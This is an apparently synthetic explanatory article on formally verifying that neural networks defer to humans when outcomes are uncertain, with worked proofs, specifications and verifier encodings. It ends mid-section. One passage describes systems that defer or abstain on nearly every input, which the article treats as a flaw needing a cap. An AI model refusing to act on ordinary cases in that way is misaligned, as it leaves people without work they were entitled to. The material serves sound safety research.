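# Formally verifying that a neural network defers to humans when its expected outcomes are uncertain

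## What it means to defer, to be uncertain and to verify

A neural network that makes decisions can be designed to hand some cases to a person, usually those in which the outcome of acting is uncertain. Researchers call this deferral. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, most often produced by a program, to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. The technical problem is to prove that a given trained network defers whenever the outcome of acting is uncertain. Most of the terms in that statement need to be defined first, and an example from hospital imaging will help define them.

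Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a severe lung condition that doctors diagnose partly from chest X-rays and often miss. Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, tested a network that reads a chest X-ray and outputs a probability that it shows signs of ARDS. In one of the arrangements they compared, a doctor's reading replaces the network's answer when that probability falls between 0.357 and 0.643. They measured accuracy as agreement with the pooled judgement of other doctors. Of 414 X-rays from 115 patients, 20.8% fell into that band, where the doctors were right 69.8% of the time and the network 59.6%. Accuracy over the whole set rose from 84.7% for the network alone to 86.9%, but the confidence intervals of these two totals overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

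Other deferring systems have the same parts. The probability is the uncertainty signal, the number that should measure how unsure the system is. The deferral gate is the rule that compares this number with a threshold to determine whether the system acts or defers. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system acts, here 79.2%. An error rate means little without the coverage. *WisdomNet* (2026), which adds a "reject" unit to a network's output layer, presents its method as able to reduce classification error to 0, but a network that rejected every input would also make no classification errors.

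### The network as a fixed function

A network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. For an X-ray, the input is the brightness of each pixel. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes the standard form, in which the function consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The raw outputs of the last layer are the logits, one for each class. Softmax converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Confidence is the highest of these probabilities.

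Kwiatkowska and Zhang use an example small enough to work by hand, with two inputs, two hidden layers and no biases:

- z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- z3 = ReLU(z1 + 3·z2) and z4 = ReLU(−z1 + 2·z2)
- y1 = z3 and y2 = −2·z3 − z4

For the input (0.1, 0), z1 and z2 are both 0.1, z3 is 0.4 and z4 is 0.1. The logits are therefore 0.4 and −0.9, and softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.79. For the input (1, 0), the logits are ten times as large and the confidence exceeds 0.99999. This confidence does not depend on whether (1, 0) resembles any input the network has classified correctly before. Confidence is one candidate for the uncertainty signal, but whether it is a good one must be judged separately.

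Training searches for the weights of a real network, which nobody writes by hand. It needs a set of examples, each pairing an input with its correct label, and a loss, a formula that scores how far the outputs are from the labels. An optimisation program changes the weights in many small steps that tend to lower the loss. When it stops, the weights no longer change, and the network is a function like the one above with far more terms. Most verification begins at this point, with what *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes as post hoc analysis of a fixed trained model. Such analysis does not show how the training went, which requires a different kind of proof.

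### What the uncertainty is about

In the ARDS case, the uncertainty is about a label, namely whether the film shows the signs. Farzaneh and colleagues also suggest that a hospital could let the system set a ventilator to smaller breaths by default when a film fits the diagnosis. The uncertainty would then be about the return of an action, meaning how well the patient does afterwards, which can be uncertain even when the diagnosis is not. A third kind of uncertainty is about what the human wants. A patient may care more about comfort than about a slightly better chance of survival, and a system that predicted the outcomes of both courses perfectly would still need to know this to choose between them.

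Work on deferring classifiers mostly concerns labels. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to returns, because its system picks the expert with the lowest expected cost for the given input, counting both prediction errors and consultation fees. But an expected cost is an average, so it doesn't measure how much the possible costs vary. For example, a rule based on expected cost treats an action that always costs 0.2 the same as one that costs 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. A requirement to defer when the outcome is uncertain would have to distinguish between them.

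The source of the uncertainty also matters. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) evaluated Google's mammography system on British screening images. The system flagged 10.9% of women for recall on images from a newer scanner, against 6.3% on images from an older scanner by the same manufacturer. They call this a distribution shift and do not mention epistemic uncertainty, but it is a fair example because more images from the newer scanner would probably narrow the gap.

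Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. On a quarter of the ARDS films, at least two doctors disagreed with the majority. Some of those films probably do not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, and training on more X-rays would not change that. A different test might settle it, so whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric depends on which measurements one takes as given.

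A probability near 0.5 can arise from either source, but the value of deferring may differ considerably between the two. On the films that divided the doctors, a doctor was right 70.2% of the time and the network 67.8%, so deferring there gains very little. The doctors' advantage was about ten percentage points on films where the network's probability was near the middle.

### Deferral by threshold and deferral by training

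The simplest deferral rule is to act only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace the idea to work by Chow in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a deferral has a fixed loss of c. If the most likely label has probability p, acting has an expected loss of 1 − p, so acting is better than deferring only when p is greater than 1 − c. The ARDS band is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 0.643, or c = 0.357, although Farzaneh and colleagues took the band from the eight-point scale on which the doctors graded films.

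A gate like this can be a few lines of ordinary code outside the network. The one in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) defers if confidence is below a threshold, if the evidence in the clinical notes does not support the proposed diagnosis, or if a check on the language of the notes returns high risk. Such a rule is easy to verify by reading it, but the numbers it takes as input are harder to verify.

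Chow's fixed cost assumes that the human is equally good at every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) drops this assumption and calls the result learning to defer. Its example is a network that is bad at detecting melanoma when the tumour lacks pigment. A plain threshold would send those cases to the doctor, but the network should keep them if the doctor is even worse at them. The training loss therefore counts the network's error when it acts and the human's error when it defers. Deferral at a fixed cost is the special case where the human's loss never varies.

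Mozannar and Sontag add a deferral output to a classifier with K labels, and the system defers when that output is the highest of the K + 1. They prove that the best possible rule defers exactly when, given the input, the expert is at least as likely to be right as the most probable label. They also construct a training loss that is consistent, meaning that minimizing it over all possible functions yields this rule.

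This rule differs from deferring when uncertain. If the best label has probability 0.9 and the expert is right with probability 0.95, then at the minimum of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, softmax gives that label 0.46 and the deferral output 0.49, so the system defers even though the label is fairly certain. If the best label has probability 0.55 and the expert is right half the time, the system acts even though its label is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The softmax values also no longer equal the label probabilities, so a verifier cannot read them as confidence in the ordinary sense.

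Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added uncertainty information to algorithms that learn when to defer. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the share of patients deferred fell from 69% to 36%. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, stayed at 0.96.

A consistency theorem applies to a loss function and does not guarantee that any particular network defers correctly. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) point out that the usual form of consistency assumes a search over all measurable functions rather than the limited family that engineers actually train. A network trained with a consistent loss, through a finite search on finite data, can therefore still defer in the wrong cases, and finding out whether it does requires examining that network.

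### What a proof adds to a test

The usual way to examine a network is to test it on held-out cases, and these tests can be very large. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in the German screening programme that tags highly unsuspicious mammograms as normal. Radiologists still read every examination, and they found 20 cancers among the 154,891 that the system had tagged normal in the AI-supported group. That rate is low, but it excludes any cancers the radiologists also missed, and it gives no way of predicting which mammogram the system will next wrongly tag as normal.

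Test results also go out of date. In the British study, Kelly and colleagues set the system's threshold with data from 2016 and ran the system silently in clinics in 2023. At two screening services it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%, so the team had to reset the threshold.

A proof covers every input in a stated set, including untested ones. It starts from a specification, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang formulate as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. Their small network can illustrate this for deferral. In this example, the gate acts only when confidence is at least 0.8, and the specification requires the system to defer whenever x1 and x2 are both within 0.04 of zero. Infinitely many inputs meet that precondition, so testing cannot check them all.

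Bounding each value over the whole square proves the property. Within the square, z1 and z2 lie between 0 and 0.08, so z3 is at most 0.32 and z4 is at most 0.16. The difference between the logits, 3·z3 + z4, is therefore at most 1.12. It is also never negative, so the prediction is always the first class, with a confidence of at most 0.754. The gate therefore defers on the entire square.

If we widen the square to 0.06, the same calculation allows a difference of up to 1.68 and a confidence of up to 0.84, so the proof fails. The property is still true, because the real maximum confidence is 0.79. The calculation overestimates it by treating z1 as large when it bounds z3 and as zero when it bounds z4, which no single input can achieve. At 0.07 the property is false. The input (0.07, −0.07) is a counterexample, because it produces a confidence of 0.82 and the gate lets the system act.

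A verifier is a program that carries out such reasoning on networks too large for hand calculation. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and the range calculation above is sound. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. The range calculation is incomplete, because at 0.06 it can only return "unknown". Complete methods scale poorly, which *E-Globe* (2026) attributes to exact verification being NP-complete. This means that the running time of every known algorithm can become impractically long as the network grows.

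Users of a proof depend on soundness, and the scoring of the field's annual contest reflects this. A correct verdict earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns none and a wrong verdict loses 150, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Even a sound method can prove something slightly different from what its user wants. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) notes that verifiers often treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step. This rounding can decide whether the gate acts when a value is close to a threshold.

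### Three kinds of guarantee

Guarantees of deferral differ in what they cover. The proof on the small square holds for every input in that region, including rare and adversarial ones. Its weakness is that the region must be defined precisely. A square around zero is easy to define, but "X-rays for which the outcome of treatment is uncertain" would need a precise definition before a verifier could use it.

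A statistical certificate bounds an error rate without describing a region, and the bound holds with a stated probability over the random draw of a sample. Suppose a system acts on 3,000 randomly drawn cases and makes no errors. If its true error rate were 0.1% or more, it would do this less than 5% of the time, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. The certificate does not rule out individual errors, and it applies only while future cases resemble the sample, a condition that the British clinics of 2023 did not meet.

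Some theorems are about an idealised agent rather than a trained network. Researchers define the agent mathematically, by its goal, its beliefs and how it chooses, and prove that under certain conditions it yields control to a mentor, meaning a trusted human or policy. These theorems can cover the return of actions and the human's wishes, which a classifier's label probabilities leave out. But the idealised agent has no weights, and the result applies to a real network only if that network satisfies the theorem's definitions, which would also have to be verified.

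## Writing the requirement as a property that can be checked

The requirement that a system defers when the outcome is uncertain follows from two claims that need different evidence. Let u(x) be the uncertainty signal for an input x, and let t be the threshold of the deferral gate. The gate claim is that the system defers whenever u(x) is above t. The signal claim is that u(x) is above t whenever the outcome of acting on x is uncertain.

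When the gate is explicit code outside the network, the gate claim holds by construction, because the code is a single comparison. Someone must still check that no action bypasses that code, but this is a check on the running system, not the network. The requirement takes nearly the same form when the network has its own deferral output, as in Mozannar and Sontag's design. The signal is then the deferral output minus the highest label output, and the threshold is zero.

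The signal claim is harder because it refers to the world. Even Chow's rule depends on the true probability of a label, which *RISAN* (2021) writes as η(x) for the positive class in the two-class case. A trained network only estimates η(x), so a verifier that has only the weights can prove facts about the estimate but not how close it is to η(x).

*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) describes a complete specification of a learned model as out of reach and recommends partial specifications, which state conditions necessary for correctness. The properties below are partial specifications, and most replace "the outcome is uncertain" with a condition that someone can evaluate. In the formulas, class(x) is the network's prediction, conf(x) is its confidence, and the system acts when conf(x) is at least τ. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ⇒ means "implies", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".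 For a signal u(x) other than confidence, u(x) > t replaces conf(x) < τ.

### Properties of single inputs

The most direct property is that the system acts only if it is correct near labelled points. Let x* be an input with the correct label y*, and let ε be a small distance:

∀x: dist(x, x*) ≤ ε ⇒ conf(x) < τ ∨ class(x) = y*

Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025) study a closely related property, relaxed robustness, in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*. One of their networks classifies a photograph as a horse with 85.64% confidence. Changing each pixel by up to 16/255 of the brightness range can change the answer to "deer", but with only 24.13% confidence. No wrong answer within that distance reaches 80% confidence, so the network satisfies relaxed robustness at that threshold, even though it fails ordinary robustness, which forbids any change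 of class.

The formula compares class(x) with the network's answer on x*, not with the correct label y*, so it can hold even when the network confidently misclassifies x*. Running the network once on x* and comparing its answer with y* detects this mistake. The property needs labelled examples, a distance measure and an ε small enough that the correct label cannot change within that distance. The proof covers only the neighbourhoods of those examples, and a new patient's X-ray will usually lie outside all of them.

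Another property requires low confidence on a named region U of unfamiliar inputs:

∀x ∈ U: conf(x) < τ

The verifier needs an explicit definition of U, the set of inputs on which the system must defer. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) defines it as small neighbourhoods around unfamiliar images, such as pictures of letters given to a network that reads digits. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) defines it as everything beyond a computed distance from the training data. Ordinary ReLU networks can fail the distance-based requirement badly because they can assign arbitrarily high confidence to inputs far from the data. Both definitions address epistemic uncertainty, so neither requires the system to defer on an X-ray that is ambiguous but closely resembles the training data.

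A single input is enough to refute either of these properties, so standard verifiers that can handle softmax or an approximation of it can check both.

### Properties of pairs of inputs

A property that compares inputs with one another can cover the whole input space without labels. The simplest version requires any two inputs within ε of each other to receive the same class. This is too strict, because two inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) points out that only degenerate networks, which give every input the same label, can satisfy it. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's small network is degenerate in this way, because its second logit never exceeds its first.

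Their 2024 definition therefore applies only to pairs in which at least one input has high confidence. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, relax it further and require high confidence on both:

∀x, x′: dist(x, x′) ≤ ε ∧ conf(x) ≥ τ ∧ conf(x′) ≥ τ ⇒ class(x) = class(x′)

They argue that a disagreement involving a low-confidence prediction is acceptable, because a person may inspect that prediction anyway. They illustrate the difference with a network that takes a single number x and outputs the logits x and 0. Its confidence reaches 0.75 only when x is above about 1.1 or below about −1.1. With τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5, the 2026 property holds because the two confident regions are about 2.2 apart, which is more than ε. The 2024 property fails because the inputs 1.1 and −0.4 are only 1.5 apart, and the network assigns the first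 to one class with high confidence and the second to the other class with a confidence of 0.60. A system that defers when confidence is below 0.75 would defer on −0.4, so the 2026 property suits a deferring system better.

Because the property uses no labels, a network that is confidently wrong across an entire region can satisfy it. Checking the property also takes a lot of computation. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) classes it as a relational specification, meaning that it links several runs of the network and can't be expressed as local robustness. The general method is self-composition, which joins two copies of the network into one larger network and verifies the result. Athavale and colleagues reported in 2026 that tools for local robustness scale to thousands of neurons, while the previous method for pairs of runs reached 15 ReLU neurons and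 their own reaches 500.

Sensor failure also leads to a property of pairs. Let T be the set of working sensors, S a subset of T, and x_S the input that remains when only the sensors in S report:

∀x, ∀S ⊆ T: u(x_S) ≥ u(x_T)

The formula means that losing a sensor never lowers the uncertainty signal. Moayedikia (2026) explains in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* that if confidence does not respond to a missing source, an operator cannot tell a prediction based on full information from an equally confident one based on less. *Calibrating Multimodal Learning* (2023) measures the share of test samples on which confidence rises after one source is removed. This measurement can refute the property but cannot prove it. The formula must specify exactly what the network receives when a sensor is missing. For a degraded sensor, it must also include a model of the degradation, such as added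 noise.

Some designs satisfy the property automatically. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) combines Gaussian estimates, each weighted by a reliability score. For a single quantity with all reliability scores equal to 1, the precisions (one divided by the variance) add up. If the prior has precision 1, the camera 4 and the radar 2, the combined variance is 1/7, and without the radar it is 1/5. Removing a sensor can only increase the variance. This holds even if the learned scores fail to detect corruption, so it does not rule out a variance that is too low because a fogged camera kept a high score. With fixed scores, the variance also stays the same whether or not the camera and radar agree.

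The property is stricter than probability theory requires. Suppose a patient has a 1% risk of a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. A positive result lowers the probability that the patient is healthy from 99% to about 92%, so removing that result would correctly raise confidence again. More information reduces uncertainty on average, but not in every case. A designer who requires the property in every case therefore accepts some extra deferrals when sensors are missing.

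### Properties of a distribution

Calibration comes closest to the signal claim, because it compares confidence with how often the network is right. Let X be a randomly drawn future case and Y its correct label:

∀p: P(class(X) = Y, given that conf(X) = p) = p

If a network is calibrated, 80% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.8, for example, should be correct. Calibration concerns frequencies in a population, so no single input or pair of inputs can refute it. Estimating it is a statistical task that requires a defined population and labelled cases drawn from it.

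Calibration is an average, so errors in different groups can cancel out. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.8 on two equally large groups of patients and is right for 95% of the first group and 65% of the second. It is calibrated at 0.8 overall, but a gate set at 0.75 would let it act on every patient in the second group, where it is wrong 35% of the time. Requiring calibration within each group would prevent this, but only for groups named in advance.

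### Properties of a sequence of actions

The properties above treat each decision separately. A system can also make a series of confident decisions and then defer when the human no longer has a useful choice, as when a car accelerates towards an obstacle and hands over just before the collision. Temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, can express the requirement that no action removes the human's later choice. The operator G means "at every moment":

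G [the system acts ⇒ the human can still reach an acceptable outcome afterwards]

The phrase "can still reach" adds an implicit quantifier, because it means that there is a course of action with which the human can succeed. A measurable condition is easier to check. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues write the requirement for an automatic braking system as G [vehicle moving ⇒ distance to obstacle > Δ]. A large enough Δ would also preserve the driver's option to take over and stop the car. At 20 metres per second, a driver who needs two seconds to take over travels 40 metres before reacting, and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 40, so Δ should be at least 80 metres.

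Checking such a formula requires a model of the environment and of how the human reacts, and the analysis must follow the network's outputs through that model over many steps. The check also requires a list of the choices to preserve. For a car, the list should obviously include being able to stop, but a list for medical treatment would be much harder to agree on.

### A cap on needless deferral

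A system that always defers can satisfy every property so far. If confidence is below τ on every input, the properties about labelled points, unfamiliar regions and similar pairs all hold, and a constant signal never falls when a sensor fails. Because the system never acts, it also cannot remove a human's choice by acting. It can even be calibrated, since a network that ignores its input and reports the overall frequency of each label is calibrated and never acts if the most common label has a frequency below τ.

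This problem also arises in practice. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) describes a classifier that avoids adversarial errors by abstaining more often, until it becomes trivial because it answers "don't know" even on natural inputs. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* notes that ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, always returns low confidence when its temperature parameter is high, so its low confidence is uninformative. A specification therefore needs at least one property that a system would fail if it always deferred.

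A cap can apply near individual inputs. What Afzal and colleagues call strong robustness applies to an input x* on which confidence is at least τ₁, and requires it to stay above a lower value τ₂ nearby:

∀x: dist(x, x*) ≤ ε ⇒ class(x) = class(x*) ∧ conf(x) > τ₂

If τ₂ equals the gate's threshold, the system keeps acting throughout the neighbourhood. One of their examples fails this test even though the predicted class stays the same. A small change to the pixels lowers the network's confidence that an image shows a ship from 96.17% to 22.21%, so a gate would defer although the answer is still correct. Like the other properties of single inputs, this one covers only the neighbourhoods of chosen examples.

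A cap can also apply to a population, as a minimum coverage c:

P(conf(X) ≥ τ) ≥ c

*AbstainGNN* (2026) distinguishes methods that fix the coverage and then choose the best cases to act on from methods that penalize each deferral. A coverage target guarantees that the system acts often enough but not that it acts on the right cases, so it must be used with the other properties.

*Active Learning with Neural Networks* (2022) defines a stricter condition for two classes, which it calls proper abstention:

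∀x: the system defers on x ⇒ ½ − γ ≤ η(x) ≤ ½ + γ

This is the converse of the original requirement. If both held for the same band, the system would defer exactly when the label was uncertain. But the formula contains the true probability η(x), so a verifier cannot check it from the weights. The paper proves that the formula holds for classifiers that a particular learning algorithm produces.

The cap also conflicts with the safety properties. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves a trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness to attack, however one chooses the region in which to abstain. This conflict can affect a proof. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues trained a network on data from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and checked whether changing a person's ethnicity could change a confident classification. At a confidence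 threshold of 0.99 the verifier found counterexamples, and at 0.999 it proved the property. The proof does not establish how many defendants the network classifies with confidence above 0.999. If there are few, a gate set there would defer almost every case.

### The specification problem

Several of these formulas contain a condition that someone must define, such as the unfamiliar region U. Defining it is often the hardest step when the inputs are images. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) wanted to prove that a driving network never suggests a strong left turn when the road bends strongly to the right. They concluded that "the road strongly bends to the right" is practically impossible to write as constraints on pixels. Seshia and colleagues consider a formal specification "very hard, if not impossible" for any task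 that imitates human perception.

The condition "the road is ambiguous" is at least as difficult to formalize. A shadow or a slight camera movement changes thousands of pixel values without making the road any clearer, while a few missing pixels of lane marking may make it ambiguous. Dropping the condition and checking all possible images does not help either. Cheng and colleagues report that verification over the full range of pixel values always produces counterexamples, such as images without texture, that experts reject because they are so unlike real camera images.

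A related difficulty appears even when people can state the condition in their own terms. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, divide the proof for a program that contains a neural network into three lemmas:

- The program is safe if its learned component satisfies a property Φ, stated in meaningful units such as metres.
- The component satisfies Φ if the network satisfies a property Ξ, stated in terms of the network's own normalised inputs and outputs.
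- The trained network satisfies Ξ.

Interactive theorem provers, in which a person guides the proof, suit the lemma about the program, and automatic verifiers suit the lemma about the trained network. Neither suits the lemma that connects Φ with Ξ. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for proving this connection the embedding gap. Closing this gap would not solve the problem with ambiguous roads, because their approach assumes that someone has already written Φ.

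### Partial remedies

A requirement is much easier to specify when a network has only a few inputs and each has a physical meaning. Daggitt and colleagues verify a controller that keeps a car on a straight road in a crosswind, using the current and previous sensor readings of the car's sideways position. If both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the controller's output plus twice the current reading minus the previous one must lie between −1.25 and 1.25. Their tool, Vehicle, automatically translates this into the network's normalised units, in which 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. A deferral condition for such a car could be just as simple, such as requiring the system to defer whenever the two readings differ by more than 2 metres.

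A formula over the system's inputs cannot require it to defer because of something those inputs leave out. Ice or a pedestrian, for example, would not appear in the car's two readings. The proof that the car stays on the road also assumes that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 units and that the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time.

For images, a simulator can supply the missing meaning. Seshia and colleagues describe a scene by a list s of meaningful features, such as the positions of cars and the parameters of the road, and write R for the rendering procedure that turns s into an image. They use R to define robustness to small changes in the scene, but the same idea can express deferral. If A is the set of scenes in which, say, less than a fifth of the lane marking is visible, the property is:

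∀s ∈ A: conf(R(s)) < τ

The condition is now easy to write, but the proof covers only images that the simulator can produce. It applies to a real camera only if R reproduces everything about real images that affects the network, and proving that would require another specification of what real images look like. The verifier must also analyse R together with the network. Seshia and colleagues think both the choice of features and the rendering process need much more work.

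A reference network can instead serve as the condition itself. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls this a specification network and suggests that researchers, companies or regulators could supply it. If g is a network that labels images as clear or ambiguous, the deferral property becomes:

∀x: g(x) = "ambiguous" ⇒ conf(x) < τ

A verifier can check this because g is also a fixed function. But the proof establishes only that the system defers when g classifies a road as ambiguous. It doesn't establish that g detects ambiguous roads, which is the signal claim applied to a different network. Using g may still be worthwhile, since a regulator could test one reference network thoroughly and use it to examine many products.

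Cheng and colleagues tried a version of this on a driving network from Audi. They trained a small network, called a characterizer, to recognise a road condition from the values in the driving network's last layers. They used it to prove, under certain assumptions, that the driving network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead there. The proof assumed that the last layers' values stay within the range seen in the training data, so a monitor has to check this while the car drives.

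The proof also depends on the characterizer being right about every image. Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that an image has the condition but the characterizer misses it, and weaken the guarantee so that it holds with probability 1 − γ. When the condition is rare, this guarantee can look stronger than it is. If 2% of images show an ambiguous road and γ is 1%, the guarantee holds with 99% probability, but the characterizer misses half of the ambiguous roads.

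The trained characterizer did little better than chance at recognising some conditions, such as traffic in adjacent lanes. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to networks discarding information that their outputs do not need. Signs of ambiguity could be lost in the same way. Training a network only to output the next waypoint does not directly require it to preserve signs that a scene is unclear, and if they are discarded before the last layers, a characterizer attached there could not recover them.

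## Checking a deferral property on one trained network

A verifier can check a deferral property on a trained network when the property's condition is defined explicitly, such as by a range for each input. An engineer fixes the weights, bounds the input region and encodes the gate as a condition on the outputs. The verifier then computes bounds on the outputs. If those bounds are too loose, it splits the region into cases. It returns a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

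### A check by hand

The following network has one input, x, and two classes, A and B:

- h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x)
- logit A = 4·(h1 + h2) and logit B = 0

The system defers when confidence is below 80%. The claim is that it defers for every x from −0.3 to 0.3.

Fixing the weights means saving the exact function that will run in deployment. Engineers usually export a real network to ONNX, a standard file format. If the deployed software rescales inputs before passing them to the network, the file or the specification has to include that step. Any later fine-tuning changes the weights, so the proof no longer applies.

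The input region here is a single range, while an image would usually need one for each pixel. The engineer encodes the gate by converting the confidence threshold into a threshold on the logits. With two classes, confidence is 1/(1 + e^−g), where g is the gap between the higher and the lower logit. Confidence reaches the 80% threshold when e^−g is 1/4, so the system defers exactly when g is below ln 4, or 1.386. Logit A is never negative, so in this network the gap equals logit A.

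The simplest way to bound the gap is to compute the range of possible values at each layer in turn. Both hidden units lie between 0 and 0.3, so logit A is at most 4·(0.3 + 0.3) = 2.4. A gap of 2.4 would mean 92% confidence, so this calculation does not prove the claim. The bound is too high because it combines the value of h1 at x = 0.3 with the value of h2 at x = −0.3.

Splitting the region at 0 removes the problem. For x from 0 to 0.3, h2 is always 0, so logit A is at most 1.2 and confidence is at most 77%. The same result holds for the other half, with h1 and h2 exchanged. The system defers on both halves, which proves the claim.

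If we widen the region to run from −0.4 to 0.4, the bound on each half is 1.6. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that the property fails. But the network does violate the property at x = 0.4, where logit A is 1.6, confidence is 83% and the system acts. Anyone can check this counterexample by running the network once.

The gap first reaches 1.386 at a distance of about 0.347 from zero. The designer could restore the property on the wider region by raising the threshold to 84%, but this would cause more deferrals everywhere. Adding a line of code that defers whenever x is more than 0.34 and at most 0.4 from zero would also restore it and affect only those inputs.

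The usual input format for verifiers describes a counterexample rather than the property itself. For the wider region, the engineer would write that x lies between −0.4 and 0.4 and that logit A exceeds logit B by at least 1.386. Ladner and colleagues explain that "unsat" then means no such input exists, so the property holds, while "sat" means the tool has found a counterexample.

### Softmax with more than two classes

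With more than two classes, the gap between the two highest logits no longer determines confidence. Let g be this gap and m the number of classes. In the softmax formula, the runner-up adds e^−g to the denominator, and each of the other m − 2 classes adds something between 0 and e^−g. Confidence therefore lies between two values:

1/(1 + (m − 1)·e^−g) ≤ confidence ≤ 1/(1 + e^−g)

In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Afzal and colleagues use the upper value to replace "confidence is below b" with the linear test g < δ, where δ = −ln(1/b − 1). For b = 80%, δ is again 1.386. If a verifier proves that the gap g stays below 1.386, confidence stays below 80% for any number of classes, so the proof is valid for the real softmax gate.

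The approximation can produce false alarms, though. When an input fails the linear test, the network's confidence may still be as low as 1/(1 + (m − 1)·e^−δ). With ten classes and a threshold of 80%, this is 1/(1 + 9/4), or 30.8%, which occurs when one logit is 1.386 and the other nine are 0. The real gate would defer on that input, but the linear test counts it as a violation. The lowest confidence at which an input can fail the test is 67.9% with ten classes and a threshold of 95%, and 3.9% with 100 classes and a threshold of 80%. With two classes, the linear test is exact.

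An engineer should therefore compute the actual softmax on every counterexample the verifier returns. If the confidence is below 80%, the run has neither proved nor refuted the property. A designer who can still choose the gate could avoid this problem by having it compare the gap itself with 1.386, which makes the linear test exact.

A cap on needless deferral requires proving that the system acts, which takes a different test. The gap must be large enough to guarantee a confidence above 80% even if all the other classes tie with the runner-up. For ten classes, the gap must exceed ln 36, or 3.58. An input that fails this test could still have a confidence of up to 97.3%. When the gap is between 1.386 and 3.58, neither linear test determines whether the system acts or defers.

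Athavale and colleagues (2024), working on pairs of inputs, used the same two bounds on softmax but kept them as functions of the logits. Afzal and colleagues fix the threshold in advance, so any verifier can process the linear comparisons that remain.

### The property as extra layers

These comparisons can still combine in ways that verifiers handle badly. With ten classes, "no class leads by 1.386" means that for each class, at least one of the nine others comes within 1.386 of it or exceeds it. The formula therefore has ten groups of nine comparisons, with "or" inside each group and "and" between the groups. Relaxed robustness, which accepts a changed answer with low confidence, adds another "or" for the case where the class stays the same.

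The standard format for specifications, VNN-LIB, can express such formulas, but Afzal and colleagues report that most leading verifiers work best with conditions joined only by "and" or only by "or". Rewriting a formula as a list of alternatives can make it exponentially longer, and changing a verifier to handle the original formula requires detailed knowledge of the verifier's code.

Their solution is to let the network compute the condition itself. A simplified version for three classes, with logits y1, y2 and y3, needs two extra steps:

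- s1 = ReLU(y2 − y1 + 1.386) + ReLU(y3 − y1 + 1.386), with s2 and s3 defined in the same way for the other two classes
- r = ReLU(η − s1) + ReLU(η − s2) + ReLU(η − s3), where η is a small positive number

The value s1 is 0 exactly when class 1 leads both other classes by at least 1.386, so adding ReLUs expresses "and". Adding them can also express "or", but only if a true condition gives a positive number instead of 0. Subtracting s1 from η does this. If any class leads by at least 1.386, r is at least η, so proving that r stays below η on the whole region proves that the system defers there.

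The added layers use the same operations as the rest of the network, so a verifier only has to check one inequality on one output. The number of added neurons grows in proportion to the formula's length. For the kinds of formulas Afzal and colleagues tested, a counterexample under the general construction may miss the original condition by up to 2η. They set η to 0.0001 and found no counterexamples with such an error in their experiments.

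### Tighter bounds from linear relaxation

Carrying ranges through the layers treats h1 and h2 as independent. Linear relaxation avoids this by bounding each neuron with a linear function of its inputs. If a ReLU's input lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output is never above the line that joins its values at l and u.

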